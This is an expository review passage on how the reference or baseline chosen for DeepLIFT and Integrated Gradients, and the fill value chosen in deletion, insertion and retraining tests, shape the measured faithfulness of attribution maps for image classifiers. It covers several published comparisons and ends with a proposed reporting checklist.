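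Sturmfels and colleagues made a similar comparison on colour photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They took 1,000 images that Inception V4 classified correctly and computed attribution maps with references including constant colours, blurred copies, noise and training images. When the references were drawn from a distribution, they averaged over many of them with Expected Gradients. As a control, they ranked the pixels at random.

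One test replaced the highest-scoring pixels with either the mean or a blurred copy of the photograph, and tracked the logit of the correct class. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the replacement pixels were also blurred.

The other test removed a box around the map's centre of mass. All the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest this is because the object is usually near the middle of an ImageNet photograph, so even a random map has its centre in roughly the right place. This test is too coarse to distinguish one reference from another.

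The test on the highest-scoring pixels is evidence that the reference affects faithfulness, because it compared closely related methods on the same network and photographs. The size of the effect is unclear because the results appear only as curves. It is also unclear why the training images and the noise did well. Both were averages over many references, so the averaging could have helped as much as the content of the images.

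Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every reference the same number of samples, although constant colours need fewer, and that they tried only one strength of blur and one of Gaussian noise. They also acknowledge that the network has never seen photographs with missing pixels, so its output may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because the removed pixels were important. They conclude that no reference has been shown to be the best.

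### Three references in one table

The clearest numbers come from Kim and colleagues, who in May 2026 compared three references on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18. They tested ordinary Integrated Gradients and two versions that change the path, a guided version and their own spectral version. Their measure, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Highest minus lowest |
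|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

For ordinary Integrated Gradients, replacing the zero reference with a blurred copy of the image nearly doubles the score. This is a larger gain than switching to the guided path with the zero reference (0.098). Random variation is unlikely to explain a difference of this size, because the same three methods with a zero reference scored within 0.004 of this table's values in the paper's main comparison.

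The ranking of the methods also depends on the reference. The spectral version leads clearly with a zero reference, the guided version leads narrowly with the mean colour, and even ordinary Integrated Gradients beats the guided version with a blurred copy. Comparisons of new methods that use only a zero reference may therefore partly measure how well each method works with that reference.

No reference is best for all three methods, so it is hard to call any reference poor in itself. With the same photographs and network, the zero reference gives the lowest score in the table with the straight path and the highest with the spectral path. Much of the poor result in the first row must therefore come from combining the zero reference with a straight line of intermediate images.

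This limits what the table implies for DeepLIFT, which never runs the network on intermediate images and so may avoid some of the problems that the spectral path removes. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients usually behave alike, which suggests that the reference also affects DeepLIFT's faithfulness, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

Kim and colleagues do not state the fill value they used for the missing pixels in DiffID. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing the fill value can change how a deletion test ranks attribution methods. If the missing pixels were blurred, for example, the blurred reference may have had an advantage.

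The colour of the zero reference is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues describe it as a black image, but if they normalised the photographs beforehand, the reference was ImageNet's average colour. In that case, the "mean" column must refer to something else, perhaps each photograph's own average colour.

The maps explain the softmax probability, whereas DeepLIFT users usually explain the logit. When Kim and colleagues switched the spectral version to logits, its DiffID fell by an average of 0.129 across nine combinations of dataset and network. That is about four times the difference the choice of reference made for the same method, so the table might look quite different for logits.

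### An experiment that would settle it for DeepLIFT

None of these studies tests DeepLIFT with several references on the same colour photographs and scores the maps for faithfulness. Shrikumar's CIFAR-10 comparison and Zhang and colleagues' maps rely on visual judgement, while Chen and colleagues measured where the attribution fell. The two sets of removal tests on photographs used Integrated Gradients and related methods. Gevaert and colleagues scored DeepLIFT against DeepSHAP, but did not say which references they used.

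The most direct way to test the conjecture is to repeat the Caltech101 part of c-Eval with the same 700 photographs, VGG19 and segments, but with different references for DeepLIFT. These would be black, the mean colour, a blurred copy of the photograph, and 100 training images whose attributions are averaged. The test would take about 72,000 backward passes, a modest amount of computing. If one of the other references brought DeepLIFT close to SHAP and LIME, the lack of calibration would be a good explanation for its poor result. If DeepLIFT still trailed them with every reference, the cause would more likely be the network, the segments or the method itself.

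Some precautions would make the result more convincing:

- **Separate photographs for choosing and testing.** The best of several references will look good partly by luck. Researchers could choose it on half of the photographs and compare it with black on the other half. With 350 photographs, two equally good references would each win between about 45% and 55% of the time, so a win rate of 60% would be hard to put down to chance.
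- **A greyscale version.** Training the same network design on colour and greyscale copies of the photographs would show whether colour is the problem. If calibration helped equally in both cases, the difficulty would lie in photographs generally.
- **A network without max-pooling.** This would test the main rival explanation for DeepLIFT's decline between digits and photographs.
- **More than one measure.** c-Eval needs no fill value, but it rewards sensitivity more than contribution. Insertion and deletion tests would complement it if the researchers ran them with several fill values. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) averages its results over black and blurred fills. Reporting each fill separately would be more useful here, because a reference that wins only when the fill resembles it has not been shown to be better.

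## Whether quality can be measured without choosing another reference

A deletion test has to put something in place of the pixels it removes. This fill value does almost the same job in the test as the reference does in DeepLIFT, and in a linear model the two jobs are identical. If the output is $F(x) = c + \sum_i w_i x_i$, replacing pixel $i$ with the fill value $b$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - b),$$

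which is the pixel's DeepLIFT score with $b$ as the reference. Suppose the test removes $d$ pixels in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$ and adds up the outputs $F_1, \dots, F_d$ after each removal. The total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} F_k = d\,F(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\; w_{u_k}(x_{u_k} - b).$$

The first pixel removed counts $d$ times in the total and the last only once, so the total is lowest when pixels are removed in descending order of $w_i(x_i - b)$. DeepLIFT with the reference $b$ ranks them in that order, so no other explanation can score better. The choice of fill value therefore determines which reference scores best.

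The two-pixel classifier from the c-Eval example shows the effect. Its output is $p_2 - 3p_1$, with a dark pixel $p_1 = 0.1$ and a bright pixel $p_2 = 0.9$. A black reference ranks the bright pixel first and a white reference ranks the dark one first. Their deletion scores, where lower is better, are:

| Explanation | Black fill | White fill |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, black reference | −0.3 | −1.3 |
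| DeepLIFT, white reference | 0.9 | −4.1 |

Each reference gets the best score when the fill has the same colour. Averaging over several fills, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, mean and blurred fills, does not make the test neutral either. In the table, the white reference has a better average (−1.6) than the black one (−0.8), but only because the white fill changes this classifier's output more.

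Pixels interact in a deep network, so the match between the reference and the fill that replaces removed pixels is less exact. The match probably still matters, because the blurred reference in Sturmfels and colleagues' removal tests did best when the fill was also a blur.

### Eleven fill values on one network

Picard and colleagues extend the argument to methods that have no explicit reference. They prove two propositions about linear models. If the test replaces pixels with zero, the best ranking is by $w_i x_i$. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference produce this ranking, as do Occlusion and RISE, which mask parts of the image. If the test instead adds random noise to a pixel, the size of the change in the output depends only on $w_i$, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best.

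If a linear model gives two pixels weights of 3 and 1, and their values are 0.1 and 0.9, setting each pixel to zero in turn changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel should rank first. Adding noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel instead changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first pixel should rank first.

The second proposition needs a small correction. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. If the test gives higher scores when the output falls, the reverse order would score better. The ranking by weight holds if the test measures the size of the change in output.

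Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs for the deletion test. They tried 11 fill values:

- zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, the photograph's own average colour, or a random colour
- uniform or Gaussian noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- two fills that scramble the image's spatial frequencies, one by strength and one by position

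The methods' ranking under deletion changed considerably with the fill value. The rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer, a network with a very different design. A researcher who wants a particular method to rank first could therefore look for a fill value that favours it.

Insertion looked much more reliable. Over 14,000 explanations, the ranking on ResNet50 stayed fairly stable across the fills, although by the linear argument insertion should be just as sensitive as deletion. Picard and colleagues traced the stability to the images used in the test. They measured how far each altered image lay from the training data by comparing the network's internal features for it with those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, compared with 20% of the deletion score. The share was lower for deletion because its score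 builds up mostly in the early steps, while much of the photograph is still intact.

An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill. Methods do well if they bring the image back to something familiar in the fewest steps, and these tend to be the same methods whatever the fill. The ranking can therefore be stable even if the test measures the wrong thing. Similarly, according to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows that the retained pixels are enough to produce a confident prediction along that particular sequence of images, but it is little evidence about other sequences.

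Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't help much. Blücher and colleagues proposed this difference as a more consistent measure, and Kim and colleagues used it in their comparison of three references. Picard and colleagues tried it with 10 fills and 12 methods and found that the ranking of the methods still depended on the fill. They suggest that the ranking looked stable in earlier tests because those tests used only fills that remove little information.

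### Searching for a fill without information

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove the information in a pixel while keeping the image close to the training data. None of the 11 fills did both. The more information a fill removed, the less the resulting images resembled the training data.

They also gave a ResNet50 images containing only fill, and it assigned most of them to a class with high confidence. The network may therefore detect evidence for some class in a grey or noisy image that looks empty to a person. The same applies to DeepLIFT's reference, which is a good reason to check the network's output for that reference.

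Generative models can fill a removed area with something realistic, but they may put back what the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map highlights the snow, so the test removes it, but the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the test gives the correct map a poor score.

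Their own proposal is an image made for each network. A photograph can be split into spatial frequencies, each with a magnitude (how strong the pattern is) and a phase (where it lies). The method fixes the magnitudes $r$ at the average for the dataset and searches for phases $\varphi$ that make the network's last hidden layer as inactive as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2, \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*}).$$

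Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image. If the search reaches zero, only the biases of the final layer contribute to the logits. The resulting images differ greatly between networks. In the experiments, these images removed more information than the usual fills and stayed closer to the training data.

The proposal has several limits. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may stop at a poor solution. The final biases can still favour some classes. An image that leaves the last hidden layer inactive when shown whole may activate it when the test pastes pieces of that image into a photograph. The researchers showed that the new fill gives a better compromise between their two criteria, but not that it ranks attribution methods correctly.

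The linear argument also applies to this image, so a deletion test with $x^*$ as the fill favours DeepLIFT with $x^*$ as the reference. The image may be a sensible choice for both, but the test cannot confirm that.

### Why looking at maps does not settle the matter

People often skip these tests and judge maps by whether they highlight the object, which can be misleading. Sturmfels and colleagues' network classified altered digits with over 99% accuracy by relying heavily on the brightness of the top-left corner, so a map that highlighted only the digit would miss much of what the network used.

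One comparison is between the Expected Gradients map, which highlights the corner, and the smoothed output of an edge detector, which traces the strokes of the digit. The edge detector never uses the network, so although its map agrees better with how people read digits, it is wrong about how this network reads them.

A black reference would make the mistake easier. In an image of a 1, the corner has a brightness of 28 out of 255, while the strokes are close to 255. Unless the corner's multiplier is much larger, the strokes get more credit, which makes the map look more convincing. Natural photographs carry the same risk, since nobody knows in advance whether a classifier relies on the bird or the branch. Sturmfels and colleagues add that networks with different designs can all classify ImageNet well but have very different maps.

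A common check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes, but the result also depends on the reference. Shih and colleagues ran this check on handwritten digits, randomising one layer after another. With a zero reference, the maps from DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients still showed the shape of the digit, as expected, because every background pixel matches the reference and scores zero whatever the weights are. With GANMEX references, the maps did change. But the generator depends on the classifier, so the references changed too, and some of the change in the maps must have come from them.

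Failing the check isn't conclusive either. Sturmfels and colleagues built another set of digits, with the class encoded in noise scattered over the whole image. On these images, Expected Gradients gave maps that looked the same for an accurate network and an untrained one.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem of unfamiliar images with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The test replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with a fill value, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network's training images contain the fill value, it is no longer unfamiliar.

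Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did better, and both combine many noisy maps.

Retraining reduces the influence of the fill value but doesn't remove it. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes ROAR as setting removed pixels to a fixed value of 0. If 0 means black and a map correctly ranks a black bird's feathers first, ROAR replaces black pixels with black. The training images stay the same, so accuracy doesn't fall and the map gets a poor score. Like a black reference, the test can't detect that black pixels matter. After ImageNet normalisation, 0 is a brownish grey, so the test misses important pixels of that colour instead.

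In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem. The shape of the removed area can reveal the class, so a retrained network can learn to recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. Their alternative, ROAD, fills each gap by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. ROAD still involves choosing a fill, and that fill resembles a blurred reference.

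*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that measured quality also depends on how researchers generate the altered data. It smoothed attribution maps with filters and pooling and measured the retrained network's accuracy on bird photographs. This matters when comparing references because averaging over many random references gives a smoother map than using one.

The most basic difficulty is that ROAR tests a new network rather than the one the map explains. Suppose that two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A correct map attributes the output entirely to that feature. When ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so the correct map scores poorly. Neighbouring pixels in photographs often share information like this. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundancy can make the test misleading for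 very simple models that ignore some of their inputs, but they consider the test valid for deep networks.

Comparing references by retraining would also take a lot of computation. Testing four references at five levels of removal requires training 20 new networks, and repeating the runs to measure random variation would require more.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid removing pixels if they know beforehand which pixels the network uses. Designing the images isn't enough to guarantee this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on pictures with informative objects in the centre and at the edges. It reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the ones in the centre. (This group is not the one behind A-FMI.)

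Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand so that it finds the most common foreground colour in an image by counting pixels. The images contain patches of several colours on a very dark grey background with the value (20, 20, 20). Only the patches are relevant. They scored each attribution map by how much of its credit fell on the relevant pixels and how well it covered them, with a pass mark of 0.5.

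Integrated Gradients passed when its reference was the background colour and failed when its reference was black. The two colours differ by only 20 steps out of 255, which most people would barely notice. Direct comparisons of references on colour images are rare, and this one looks strong at first.

The correct answer, however, also depends on a reference, because the designers count a pixel as relevant if adding it to the background, or removing it, changes the output. If the background colour is also the attribution method's reference, every background pixel automatically scores zero, so none can wrongly receive credit. The test shows that a mismatch between the background and the reference can make attributions much worse, but it doesn't show which reference to use for a photograph, which has no designated background colour. The hand-set network also responds only to exact colours, so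 it is probably more sensitive to a small mismatch than a trained network.

The same experiment gives useful evidence about removal tests. Zhang, Li and colleagues built one version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. They ranked the attribution methods with three tests and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answer. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement:

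| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Ancona and colleagues used Sensitivity-N, a test that compares the scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them. When the network reacted unpredictably, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the known answer. This fits Picard and colleagues' finding that most of the insertion score comes from unfamiliar images. The deletion ranking was closer to the known answer, but still far from correct.

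Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to use trained networks and real colour photographs. They collected 1,200 pictures of each of eight bird species, took pairs of species, and reassigned the two labels in each pair at random, so that the birds gave no information about the labels. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a stripe of shifted hue, to every picture with one of the two labels. A network can predict these labels accurately only by using the artefact.

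Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the credit in their attribution maps should have fallen on the region where the artefact could appear. None of the five methods did this consistently. The best was a version of SHAP similar to Expected Gradients, with 200 test photographs as its references. It placed 69% of the credit in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. The methods also detected a watermark more reliably than its absence, even though a missing watermark was just as informative.

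This design comes closest to a test without a second reference. It needs no fill value, and because the rest of the picture carries no information about the label, large amounts of credit there are suspect whichever reference the user chose. However, a reference that copies the photograph everywhere except in the artefact region, as a good GANMEX image would, passes too easily, because the rest of the picture then scores zero whatever the network does.

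Zhou and colleagues recommend such a "dry run" before explaining a real model. Users could calibrate DeepLIFT this way by trying each candidate reference on networks that must rely on a known artefact. The hue stripe would be especially informative for colour images, because a blurred reference preserves much of a broad band of colour and DeepLIFT might therefore give the stripe little credit. Zhou and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, and they used only one set of references.

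Two smaller studies compare references on artificial data, but their standards of correctness favour their own proposals. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a reference that resembles the data and lies on the boundary between two classes. On synthetic images, Integrated Gradients gave only positive scores with such a reference, as predicted, and mixed signs with a random one. But negative scores are not necessarily errors, since a pixel can be evidence against a class. Tan proposes the uniform colour for which the network's prediction is most uncertain, and reports that attributions using it came close to the known explanation on a toy dataset.

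### What a study should report

Every test makes some assumption about what a missing pixel looks like, so readers need to know what researchers assumed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the taxonomy from July 2026, proposes a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, though it doesn't present the list as an agreed standard. Under the third item, researchers should state whether their reference was zeros, a mean, a blurred image or something else. If they averaged over many references, they should also state how many there were and where they came from. The taxonomy argues that depending on the reference is a failure only if researchers leave their choice unstated or treat the result as the one true explanation.

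The checklist's item on the reference is too loose for colour images. "Zero" satisfies it, but zero can mean black or brownish grey, depending on the preprocessing. The checklist also has no item for the fill value, even though insertion and deletion depend on it, according to the taxonomy itself. The worked example for images specifies the reference as a blur with a width of 30 pixels, but gives an insertion score of 0.74 without naming the fill. If the insertion test also started from a blurred image, it favoured the blurred reference, and readers can't tell whether it did.

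A fuller report for DeepLIFT on photographs would include the following:

| What to report | Example | In the checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | logit of the predicted class | yes |
| Colour of the reference and preprocessing | black (0, 0, 0), then ImageNet normalisation | only in part |
| Source of multiple references | 100 random training images, with the random seed | yes |
| Network's output for the reference | probability of 0.002 for the explained class | no |
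| Gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output | under 1% | only as approximation error |
| How the researchers chose the reference | before seeing any maps, or the best of four on separate images | no |
| How they drew the map | channels summed, absolute values, top 1% capped | yes |
| Fill value in each test | black and blurred, with separate results | no |

The checks on the output and on the sum follow advice in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which aims for a gap of at most 5% with Integrated Gradients. How the map is drawn matters because absolute values hide the sign of a score, and changing the reference from black to white can reverse that sign. If two references swap ranks when the fill changes, readers can see this in the separate results but not in an average.
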